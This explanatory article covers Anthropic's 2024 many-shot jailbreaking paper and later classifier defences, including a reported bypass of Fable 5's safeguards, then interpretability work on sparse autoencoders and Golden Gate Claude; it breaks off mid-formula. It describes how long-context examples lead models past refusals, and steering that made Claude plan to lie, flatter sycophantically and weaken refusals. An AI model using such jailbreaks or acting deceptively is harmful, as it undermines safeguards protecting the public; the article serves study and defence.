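# Anthropic in spring 2024: Scaling Monosemanticity, Golden Gate Claude and Claude 3.5

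## Anthropic in April 2024 and the many-shot jailbreaking paper

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops Claude, a family of large language models and the assistant that runs on them. Siblings Daniela and Dario Amodei, who had both worked at OpenAI, founded it in 2021, according to CRN's *Amazon Completes $4B Investment In AI Startup Anthropic* (2024). In the spring of 2024 the company disclosed a security weakness, published research on the inside of its models, reported on its own safety policy and released a new model:

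- 2 April: Anthropic published a paper on many-shot jailbreaking, a weakness in its own and other companies' models.
- 20 May: it reported on its first months under its safety policy.
- 21 May: its researchers published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, on finding concepts inside a production model.
- 23 May: it let the public talk to Golden Gate Claude, a version of that model altered by the same method.
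- 28 May: Jan Leike, a safety researcher from OpenAI, joined the company.
- 20 June: it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

On 27 March, Amazon announced a further $2.75 billion investment in Anthropic, bringing its total to $4 billion, Day and Metz (2024) reported in *Amazon injects another $2.75 billion into startup founded by siblings*. According to Pulse 2.0's *Amazon Completes $4 Billion Investment In Anthropic*, Amazon held a minority stake without a board seat, and Anthropic had closed five funding deals worth $7.3 billion within a year.

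Anthropic had also released the Claude 3 family on 4 March, in three sizes: Haiku (the smallest), Sonnet and Opus (the largest). Willison (2024), in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, listed input prices from $0.25 per million tokens for Haiku to $15 for Opus. By Anthropic's own benchmark scores, Opus consistently beat OpenAI's GPT-4, which no other model had done in the year since GPT-4's release.

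### Some basic terms

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its reply one token at a time. Activations are the numbers the network computes internally while it processes an input.

Fine-tuning is further training after a model's first, much larger round. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant and teach it to refuse harmful requests. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce sample answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and a scoring system rewards the better ones. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.

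The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, which was 200,000 tokens for all three Claude 3 models. Text in the window affects the reply without changing the trained network. A model given several solved examples of a task will usually do better on the next one, which researchers call in-context learning.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Jailbreaks matter so much to Anthropic because of its safety policy. In its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic (2023) tied its safeguards to what its models can do, using a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The policy covers catastrophes that an AI model directly causes, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic placed its models at the time in ASL-2, the standard for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but add little to what a search engine offers, or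 are too unreliable to be useful. ASL-3 applies once a model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs that it could operate and copy itself without human help. Anthropic committed to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, if it could not meet the standard for the next level. It also committed not to release an ASL-3 model if expert testers could get it to help cause a catastrophe, which would rule out a model that any user could talk out of refusing such requests.

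### What the paper found

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) showed that a long context window lets a user include enough examples to lead a model into behaviour its developer trained it to refuse. The team found this weakness in Claude and in models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0, the generation before Claude 3. A separate group within the team, using its own code, got consistent results on a public benchmark. The team later published the work at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine learning conference.

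Longer context windows had only recently made the attack possible. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the post that accompanied the paper, context windows held about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, and by April 2024 some held 1,000,000 or more. Developers had lengthened them to make the models more useful. Anil and colleagues concluded that product teams should have in-house red teams test even minor-looking updates before release.

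For defenders, the most useful finding was that the effect grew predictably. It followed a power law:

−E[log P(harmful response)] = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples in the input, and P is the probability that the model gives the harmful response. The left-hand side is an average over many requests, and it is large when harmful responses are unlikely. C sets how high the curve starts, and α sets how fast it falls as examples are added. K is a floor, and if it is high enough, harmful responses stay unlikely however long the input is. Because the measure uses probabilities, it shows a growing weakness even when harmful answers are too rare to turn up in ordinary testing. A developer can therefore estimate the input length at which a model will start to fail, before selling a context window that long.

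Anil and colleagues then examined how Anthropic's ordinary safety training changed the curve. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both raised the starting point, which made short inputs less likely to succeed, but neither made the curve less steep. The team next trained models specifically on short instances of the attack paired with harmless replies. This also raised the starting point but left the slope about the same.

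A hypothetical example shows why this only delays the failure. If α is 0.5 and K is zero, training that doubles C forces an attacker to supply four times as many examples for the same result. Anil and colleagues allowed that this might be enough for a product with a small, fixed context window, but the longest windows had grown about 250-fold in little more than a year. They concluded that a lasting fix would have to flatten the curve or raise its floor, and none of their fine-tuning did either to a substantial degree. They did not rule out that a quite different kind of fine-tuning could.

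If the same mechanism underlies many-shot jailbreaking and ordinary in-context learning, flattening the curve may also stop a model from picking up a customer's house style or the format of a data set from examples. The team found power laws on harmless tasks too, such as answering trivia and common-sense questions. This is some evidence of a shared mechanism but not proof, since two different mechanisms can produce curves of the same shape. Larger models tended to learn faster from context and to be more vulnerable, so Anil and colleagues expected the problem to grow with the models unless somebody solved it.

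Shortening the context window would have prevented the attack entirely, but users would have lost the benefit of long inputs. Anthropic had more success with methods that classify and modify an input before it reaches the model. The best defence in the paper surrounded the input with warning text and cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Another, which put sample refusals in front of the input, reduced it only to 54%. These figures come from one category of harmful request, and Anthropic left for later work how much the warning text would impair ordinary use. The 2% result is therefore good evidence that a simple fix could work against the attack as it then stood, but much weaker evidence that the fix would hold against people trying to get round it.

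### The decision to publish

Before releasing the full paper, Anthropic confidentially briefed other AI developers and applied some mitigations to its own systems. In the accompanying post, it argued that wider knowledge of the attack would speed up a fix, and said it wanted developers to get used to sharing such findings with one another. It also thought someone else was likely to find the attack soon, because the attack was simple, researchers had already studied short versions of it, and long context windows were getting so much attention.

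Anthropic's main argument was that it was better to work on jailbreaks while a successful one could do only limited damage. It did not think the models of 2024 posed truly catastrophic risks, but thought future models might.

There is a serious case against publication. Anil and colleagues acknowledged that malicious actors could easily adopt the method, and that developers might never be able to mitigate it fully. Publication made the attack available to everyone at once, while the defence was partial and each developer had to build its own. Two of the models in the study, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, were free to download, and developers cannot recall or repair downloaded copies.

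Anthropic's later work supports part of this case. Its draft scale for jailbreak severity, issued in July 2026, counts how easily an attacker can obtain a technique. A public technique gets the full score on that axis and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero, so publishing a jailbreak raises its severity score. The same post endorses the security community's long-held view that responsible disclosure of software flaws does more good than harm, because defenders gain more from the reports than attackers do. The comparison with software is limited, because a software company can usually patch a flaw before the details come out, and in April 2024 nobody had a complete patch for many-shot jailbreaking.

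On balance, the decision to publish looks sound for its time. Withholding the paper would have delayed attackers, though probably not by much, and the models they could have misused in the meantime offered little that a search engine didn't. This argument depends on the models being weak, so it would not justify publishing a comparable finding about a model that can do serious harm.

### Defences in 2025 and 2026

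Anthropic has since put most of its visible effort into checks that run alongside the model, in addition to safety training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes separate AI systems, called classifiers, that screen Claude's inputs and outputs. They learn from artificial examples that Claude helps generate from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. On 10,000 machine-generated attack prompts, the classifiers cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4% and increased computing use by 23.7%.

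In February 2025, Anthropic ran a harder, public test, inviting anyone to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers. The system held for the first five of the seven days. Four participants then got answers to all eight forbidden questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across a range of requests. Conditions favoured the attackers, since an automatic grader gave them feedback and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout.

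The second generation followed in January 2026. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a detector that uses very little computation checks Claude's activations on every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The extra computation fell to about 1%, and the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Testers spent over 1,700 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. Anthropic still said that no AI system on the market was perfectly robust.

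Jailbreaks have become more dangerous as models have become more capable. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, whose hacking skills it considered dangerous without safeguards. When its safety classifiers flag a request on a sensitive topic, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic tuned the classifiers broadly enough that they also catch many harmless requests, and reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that they triggered in under 5% of sessions. An outside bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak, though the British government's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) made progress towards one in a brief first test.

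Three days after the release, the US government placed export controls on the model and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration feared hostile actors could jailbreak them. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic, unable to check its users' nationality, suspended both models for everyone. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that weaker models could do everything the bypass had unlocked, and that a new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, was blunter, describing a "supposed safe version" whose restriction had failed within days. The two accounts differ mainly over what counts as a failure. Anthropic accepts that people will get past its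 outer safeguards, and judges its safeguards by whether they keep the most harmful abilities out of reach.

Anthropic now calls full robustness "probably impossible". It aims to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale, so detection after the fact matters more. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess each conversation for misuse right after replying. On Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures exclude any misuse that both Claude and the classifier missed. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that in November 2026 Anthropic opened a public beta of a tool that looks for misuse spread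 over many requests while customers keep the data in their own cloud.

Classifiers also give no protection when they are switched off. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure that its bioweapons classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months.

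## Scaling Monosemanticity: finding concepts inside Claude 3 Sonnet

Safety training and classifiers can stop a harmful answer without anyone understanding how the model arrived at it. Anthropic's interpretability team tries to understand how models arrive at their answers by studying the activations between input and output. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic's customers were using at the time. A feature here is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or an error in computer code.

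### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neural network consists of many simple units called neurons. In language models, a neuron is often polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, so looking for the neuron that responds to a given concept works poorly. The paper's title refers to monosemantic units, which respond to only one concept. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the mismatch between neurons and concepts as a major obstacle to understanding language models.

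The superposition hypothesis offers an explanation. The activations at one point in a network are a list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in a space with one dimension per number. According to the hypothesis, a model represents each concept as a direction in this space. Because the directions only need to be nearly perpendicular to one another, a model with a few thousand dimensions can represent far more than a few thousand concepts. The slight overlap between directions causes interference, but it stays small as long as only a few concepts are present at a time. Each neuron then contributes a little to the representation of many concepts.

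If the hypothesis is right, researchers should look for directions rather than neurons. Anthropic's team had done this in 2023 with a one-layer model, which was tiny by commercial standards. It was still unclear whether the method would work on a large model. The method might need too much computation, or large models might work differently in a way that made it fail.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

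The tool in both studies was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features out of a very large set. Researchers call the full set a dictionary. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, takes the activations x and computes how strongly each feature i is present:

f_i(x) = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)

Here e_i is a list of learned weights and b_i a learned offset. The ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone, so a feature is either off or on to some degree. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each feature's strength by that feature's direction d_i and adds up the results, along with a constant c:

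x̂ = c + Σ_i f_i(x) · d_i

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over a large sample of activations:

L = E[ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ_i f_i(x) · ‖d_i‖ ]

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is an L1 penalty, which sums the strengths of the active features, each multiplied by the length of its direction, ‖d_i‖. λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Without the factor ‖d_i‖, the SAE could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction.

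An invented example with two dimensions and three features shows what each part does. Suppose a model represents bridges as (1, 0), rain as (−0.5, 0.87) and music as (−0.5, −0.87), directions spaced evenly around a circle. The first neuron responds to all three topics, so it is polysemantic. Suppose also that the encoder's weights are these same directions and its offsets are zero. A text about bridges produces the activations (1, 0). The encoder computes 1 for bridges and −0.5 for each of the others, ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and the decoder returns (1, 0), which matches the original activations.

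The three directions add up to zero, so strengths of 3, 2 and 2 would also rebuild (1, 0) exactly. The penalty for that solution is 7λ, compared with λ for using the bridge feature alone, so training favours the simpler description. But the penalty also makes the SAE underestimate feature strengths, a problem called shrinkage. With one active feature of strength s, the loss is (1 − s)² + λs, which is smallest at s = 1 − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, the SAE gives a strength of 0.9 where the true value is 1. Templeton and colleagues knew of shrinkage and thought it significantly harmed their results.

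The example also shows why superposition needs sparsity, meaning that most concepts are absent most of the time. A text about bridges, rain and music together would produce (0, 0), the same activations as a text about none of them. The overlaps are much smaller in a space with thousands of dimensions, but sparsity is still necessary.

### The experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet

The team took its activations from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, halfway through the model. This took less computation than studying the neurons within a layer, and the researchers expected the middle of the model to hold the most abstract concepts. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. To choose the size and length of the largest run, they first did smaller runs and found that the loss fell approximately as a power law in the amount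 of computation used.

On average, fewer than 300 features were active for any one token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The team called a feature dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. By that definition, 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary were dead, as were 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest dictionary therefore had only about 12 million live features, a little over four times as many as the middle one, despite being eight times its size.

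### Evidence that the features correspond to concepts

To test whether the Golden Gate Bridge feature tracked the bridge, the team had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 texts that activated the feature matched its label. When the feature was strongly active, Opus judged the text highly consistent with the label. Weak activity was less specific and sometimes occurred on text about other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers also gave the model the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Greek, Russian and Vietnamese, and in every example this feature was the most active on average. It responded to pictures of the bridge too, although the SAE was trained only on text. This is good evidence that the feature represents the bridge and not just its English name.

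Other features were more abstract. One responded to a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and invalid inputs, so the team concluded that it represented a broad range of coding errors.

Striking examples are weak evidence about the millions of other features, and the team had chosen the bridge feature partly because it was easy to interpret. To compare features with neurons, the team used random samples. For 82% of the sampled features in the smallest dictionary, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so the SAE had not simply rediscovered individual neurons. Claude 3 Opus also wrote explanations for 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then used them to predict activity on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the features.

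Some features also appeared to be steps in the model's reasoning. The team asked Sonnet to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The right answer, Sacramento, requires connecting Bryant to the Los Angeles Lakers, the Lakers to California, and California to its capital. When the researchers switched off active features one at a time, the five that mattered most to the answer represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. Several of these would have been easy to overlook, since the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active and the California feature the 97th. For a question about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the California and Los Angeles features had little effect, as one would expect. The researchers called the example somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts they found no interesting intermediate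 steps.

The researchers also used a technique called feature steering, which fixes a feature at a chosen value while the model runs. The model's behaviour usually changed to match the feature's label.

### Features related to safety

The dictionaries contained features for deception, sycophantic praise, power-seeking, biological weapons and security holes in code. One feature responded to treacherous turns, where somebody reveals hostile intentions after gaining the upper hand. The texts that activated it most included complaints about company takeovers and about online platforms that add advertising once they dominate a market.

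Such examples help explain why the team warned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. A model trained on millions of stories and news reports will have some representation of betrayal, just as it has one of bridges. Templeton and colleagues thought it was more useful to ask when these features become active, for instance during a jailbreak or when someone asks Claude about its own goals. They said they had not shown any of the features to be useful for safety, only that many plausibly could be.

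### What the dictionaries missed

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They also looked for features for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Whether a concept had a feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training data. A concept had an even chance of having its own feature if it appeared about once in every N tokens, where N is the number of live features in the dictionary. For the largest dictionary, N was roughly 12 million. For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, the dictionary would need about a billion live features.

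An SAE may still capture a concept that has no feature of its own. If a dictionary had one feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state, the two together would identify New York City. But someone searching for a rare and dangerous concept could not count on finding a single feature for it.

The team thought the full set of features was probably orders of magnitude larger than the set it had found. It considered finding every feature in every layer unworkable with its current methods, because that would take much more computation than training Claude 3 Sonnet. Studying a single layer also gives an incomplete view if the model spreads a concept over several layers, as the researchers believed it often does.

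The deepest problem was that nobody has a list of the concepts Claude 3 Sonnet actually uses, so nobody could check the dictionary against one. The researchers wanted features that explain the model, and as a stand-in they used a loss that rewards accurate reconstruction from few features. They posted the paper to arXiv, a public repository of research papers, in May 2026, and acknowledged in the abstract that they lacked rigorous methods for evaluating whether the features faithfully captured the model's computations.

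### Larger and better autoencoders

OpenAI soon made progress on some of the engineering problems. In June 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues described an SAE with 16 million features, trained on GPT-4, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They replaced the L1 penalty, which causes shrinkage, with a design called TopK that keeps only the k strongest features for each token. They also changed how training starts and added a second loss to revive dead features. In their largest SAE, 7% of the features were dead, compared with 65% in Anthropic's.

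The work confirmed that the method could run on another company's largest model, but also showed how much a reconstruction can leave out. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's real activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computation. The same SAE scored 98.2% on a more common measure, on which wiping out the activations scores zero, so a high reconstruction score can accompany a large loss of ability.

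### Comparisons with simple probes

Without a ground truth, researchers can still test whether SAEs do a practical job better than existing tools. They usually compare SAEs with probes, which are simple classifiers that learn from labelled examples to detect one property in a model's activations. If an SAE has separated the activations into the right concepts, a probe that uses only a few of the SAE's features should need less training data and be less affected by misleading data.

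Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 data sets with Google's Gemma 2 9B, a model that is free to download. For each data set, they picked whichever of five standard kinds of probe did best on a validation set, then repeated the selection with probes built on SAE features added to the options. With plenty of clean data, SAE probes were selected on 14 data sets, but adding them slightly lowered average performance on new examples. They also gave no consistent advantage when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced, labels were wrong or the kind of text changed. SAE features did help expose faults in the data sets, but the team found that simpler methods could too.

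In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on probes for detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests with jailbreaks absent from the training data. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. A probe on about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes also did worse when they used the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had lost information relevant to harmful intent.

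As a result, the DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority, though it kept SAEs as a tool. The team also doubted that a model has one true set of concepts to find, but its results do not settle that question. Harmful intent may be a mixture of many concepts, in which case a good SAE would have no single feature for it and a linear probe would do better. Still, on this evidence, a linear probe is the better choice for anyone who already knows what to look for and has labelled examples. The safety classifiers that Anthropic introduced in January 2026 also begin with a check of Claude's activations that takes little compute.

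SAEs still have an advantage over probes when researchers don't know what to look for, because SAEs find features without labels, while a probe can only find a property that someone has thought to label. Templeton and colleagues had argued for SAEs partly for this reason. Smith and colleagues saw some of this benefit when they learned from SAE features that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, a flaw that could have misled every probe in the study. They thought they could have found it by other means, given more time.

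### From features to circuits

Anthropic next studied how features work together. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues replaced SAEs with cross-layer transcoders. An SAE rebuilds the activations at one point, while a transcoder learns to reproduce what the neurons compute between one point and the next. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder can also contribute to all later layers, which addresses the problem of concepts spread over several layers. The researchers could then graph how features led from a prompt to an answer, whereas the Kobe Bryant example had only shown which features mattered.

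Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced the neurons of a smaller, 18-layer model with its largest transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. They had excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident, so the easiest cases did not inflate the figure. To study a particular prompt, they add back the transcoder's errors, which makes the output match exactly. The reconstruction may still reach that output differently from the model, so they tested their graphs by disturbing features in the original model. The effects were generally consistent with the graphs, with some deviations. They still called current methods of this kind an imperfect way to identify features.

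### Tests with known answers

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so researchers have since tested SAEs on artificial activations built from directions they chose themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) packed 3,200 directions into 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. They then trained four recent types of SAE on these activations. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common ones. Anthropic had seen the same bias towards frequent concepts in Claude, and the fact that its SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance does not prove that they found the right features.

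The artificial data left out the correlations between concepts that real text contains. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) included correlations and hierarchies in a larger artificial benchmark, *SynthSAEBench*, and again found that good reconstruction did not guarantee good features. One type of SAE improved its reconstruction by exploiting the interference between directions, without learning the directions.

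Korznikov and colleagues also questioned the scores researchers use to evaluate SAEs on real models. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B but forced each feature's direction to stay close to a random starting point. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs. On a test of editing facts in the model, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. If nearly random directions can score this well, researchers cannot conclude from a high score that an SAE has learned the model's own concepts.

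The "nearly random" directions could still learn something, however. The rule required each one to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. A direction can meet that requirement and still have a similarity of 0.6 with something it has learned, which is far above chance in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the editing score fell to around 0.6. They described their findings as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves. The result weakens the comparison in *Scaling Monosemanticity* between randomly chosen features and neurons, which relied on a similar interpretability score. It weakens the case for the Golden Gate Bridge feature less, because that case rests on several kinds of evidence.

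A further test is whether a second SAE finds the same features as the first. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with 5 million tokens. Yet in one set-up on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the features had a strict match in the reference at that point, and 29% did with 50 million tokens. More data would probably raise the share further, but earlier studies they review found substantial differences even between SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points. The features that differed carried little of the information, and the full sets captured similar information. An SAE may therefore describe a model's activations well overall while many of its features are partly accidents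 of training. Anyone relying on a single feature, such as one for deception, should first check that another SAE finds it too.

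## Golden Gate Claude: changing behaviour through one feature

The texts that activate a feature show what it responds to, but not whether the model uses it. Templeton and colleagues tested this by changing features in Claude 3 Sonnet one at a time and comparing the answers. Golden Gate Claude was a public demonstration of one such change.

### How feature steering works

The researchers made the change at the point in the model where they had trained their SAEs. Feature steering has four steps:

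1. Run the SAE on the activations x to get the reconstruction x̂, and record the error e = x − x̂, which is everything the SAE missed.
2. Set one feature, j, to a chosen value v, and leave the other features as they are.
3. Run the decoder on the edited features and add e back.
4. Run the rest of the model on the result.

They did this at every token, so the change affected how the model read the question as well as how it wrote the answer.

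As before, f_i is the strength of a feature, d_i its direction and c a constant. The original activations x and the steered activations x′ are then:

x = c + Σ_i f_i · d_i + e

x′ = c + Σ_(i≠j) f_i · d_i + v · d_j + e

Subtracting the first line from the second cancels everything except the terms for feature j, which leaves:

x′ = x + (v − f_j) · d_j

Steering therefore adds one feature's direction to the activations, multiplied by the feature's new value minus its old one. If the two values are equal, nothing changes. This holds only because the researchers add the SAE's reconstruction error back. Otherwise, the model would run on an imperfect reconstruction, and its answers would get worse whichever feature they chose.

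In the invented example of bridges, rain and music, the bridge direction is (1, 0) and the rain direction is (−0.5, 0.87). Suppose a text about rain produces the activations (−0.4, 0.9). The SAE gives the rain feature a strength of 0.98 and the bridge feature a strength of zero, so its reconstruction is (−0.49, 0.85) and the error is (0.09, 0.05). Setting the bridge feature to 10 changes the reconstruction to (9.51, 0.85), and adding the error gives (9.6, 0.9). The short formula gives the same answer: (−0.4, 0.9) + (10 − 0) · (1, 0) = (9.6, 0.9). The information about rain is still there, but the bridge component is now much larger. At a token where the bridge feature already had a strength of 1, steering would add only 9.

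Templeton and colleagues measured steering values in multiples of the feature's highest activity in the SAE's training data. They could also use negative values, which the encoder never produces, to push the activations the opposite way. Interesting results typically required values outside the normal range. The team suspected this was because steering changed only one feature, while related features are normally active together. They mostly used values between −10 and 10. At around 100 times the maximum, in either direction, the model typically produced nonsense, such as the same token repeated indefinitely.

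System prompts and fine-tuning are more familiar ways to change a model's behaviour. A system prompt is text that a developer places before the user's message, and the model processes it like any other text. Fine-tuning changes the network's weights. Feature steering edits the model's activations without adding text or changing the weights, so the original behaviour returns as soon as the developer stops editing.

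### The steering experiments

The team steered a range of features:

| Feature | Setting (multiple of maximum) | Effect on Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | Identified itself as the bridge |
| Transit infrastructure | 5 | Mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not |
| Addition in code | 5 | Treated a function that multiplies as one that adds, and answered 3 for 1 and 2 |
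| Sycophantic praise | 5 | Called a user who claimed to have invented "stop and smell the roses" an unmatched genius |
| Secrecy | 5 | Planned, while thinking out loud, to lie to the user |
| AI assistant | −2 | Described itself as a person |

The researchers turned the code-error feature up and down. At 3 times its maximum activation, the model invented an error message for a correct program. At −5 times, it ignored a real bug and gave the output the program would have produced without the bug. When the researchers added a marker for a new line of code to the prompt, the model rewrote the function correctly, though this depended on the prompt's details.

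Another experiment concerned honesty. When a user asked Claude to forget a word, it claimed that it had, but a model of this kind cannot erase what it has just read. The team noticed that a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply. When they set that feature to twice its maximum, Claude gave the word and explained that it could not forget it. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer. The team had not expected a feature for internal conflict to matter here, so the case illustrates the benefit of finding features without labels. But the experiment used a single, simple prompt, and correcting a false claim about forgetting is much easier than exposing a lie that a model is trying to protect.

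Steering can also weaken a model's trained refusals.

The researchers labelled the features from texts that activated them, then used those features to steer the model on prompts where they were inactive. A wrong label probably would not have predicted the effect, so these results are much stronger evidence for the labels than more examples of activating text would have been. They do not show how often steering works, because the researchers chose the features and prompts and judged the answers by reading them.

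### The public demo

Anthropic put Golden Gate Claude online for 24 hours from 23 May 2024. Anyone could use it by clicking a Golden Gate logo on Claude's website. Anthropic warned that the model might behave in unexpected and even jarring ways. The company did not announce the steering strength, so the demo may not have used the setting of 10 from the paper.

When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It wrote a love story about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison (2024) asked it to name a pet pelican, and it first suggested "Golden Gate", in honour of the bird's orange colour and "beautiful suspension cables". Its recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels called for bridge bricks and a gallon of seawater. A notice below the answer said not to expect reasonable responses. Willison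 found the model "absurdly fun and weird", and when it disappeared, he wrote that people would miss it.

Anthropic said it wanted people to see the impact its interpretability work could have. It was more confident that it was beginning to understand how language models work because it could find and alter features inside them. It also hoped that adjusting features for things like deception or dangerous code could eventually make models safer.

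The demo is convincing evidence that the feature has a causal effect. Any large disturbance to the activations might have spoiled the pretzel recipe, but there is no particular reason to expect a disturbance in an arbitrary direction to fill it with bridges and fog.

Golden Gate Claude is much weaker evidence of control. Anthropic called the intervention a "precise, surgical change", which is fair in that it altered one direction at one point in the network, but its effect on the assistant was very imprecise. Users could not get a usable recipe, and a developer who wanted Claude to mention the bridge occasionally could have just asked it to. Templeton and colleagues had used steering to check what features do, not to build a better way of controlling a model.

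### Comparisons with other methods

The paper included a small comparison between feature steering and a simpler method. For each of seven cases in which feature steering had worked, the team built an alternative direction from one or two examples of text. They subtracted the average activations on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it, then added multiples of the difference to the model's activations. This worked about as well as the feature in two cases. In the other five, including sycophancy, secrecy and code errors, only the feature produced useful results.

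This comparison favoured features because the researchers started from cases where features had succeeded and gave the alternative very little data. They acknowledged that other methods might do as well or better with more examples.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) tested steering more systematically, using 29 features related to social bias and political views at strengths from −20 to 20. Researchers measured general ability with two sets of multiple-choice questions, one covering many subjects and one on medical research. Steering any of the 29 features between −5 and 5 had relatively little effect on ability, but accuracy fell sharply beyond that range. If *Scaling Monosemanticity* used the same units, its bridge experiment at 10 was well outside the −5 to 5 range.

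Within this range, some features had the effects their labels suggested. Raising a feature for multiple perspectives to 5 reduced the overall score on a bias test by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%, without lowering accuracy. Raising an anti-abortion feature from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%.

Other effects were harder to predict. Over the same range, a feature for awareness of gender bias increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the immigration feature changed them by only 3.9%. Anthropic's explanation was that researchers identify a feature by the texts that activate it, but the rest of the model may not use it in the corresponding way. It concluded that feature steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes. In a preliminary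 comparison, changing the prompt was about as effective and specific as steering.

The study had only 29 features out of millions, and its multiple-choice questions could not measure the quality of longer answers. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, covered far more concepts and had models write full responses. They tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in Google's Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, the model had to follow ordinary instructions while working the concept into its answer. Another language model then gave the answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

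score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

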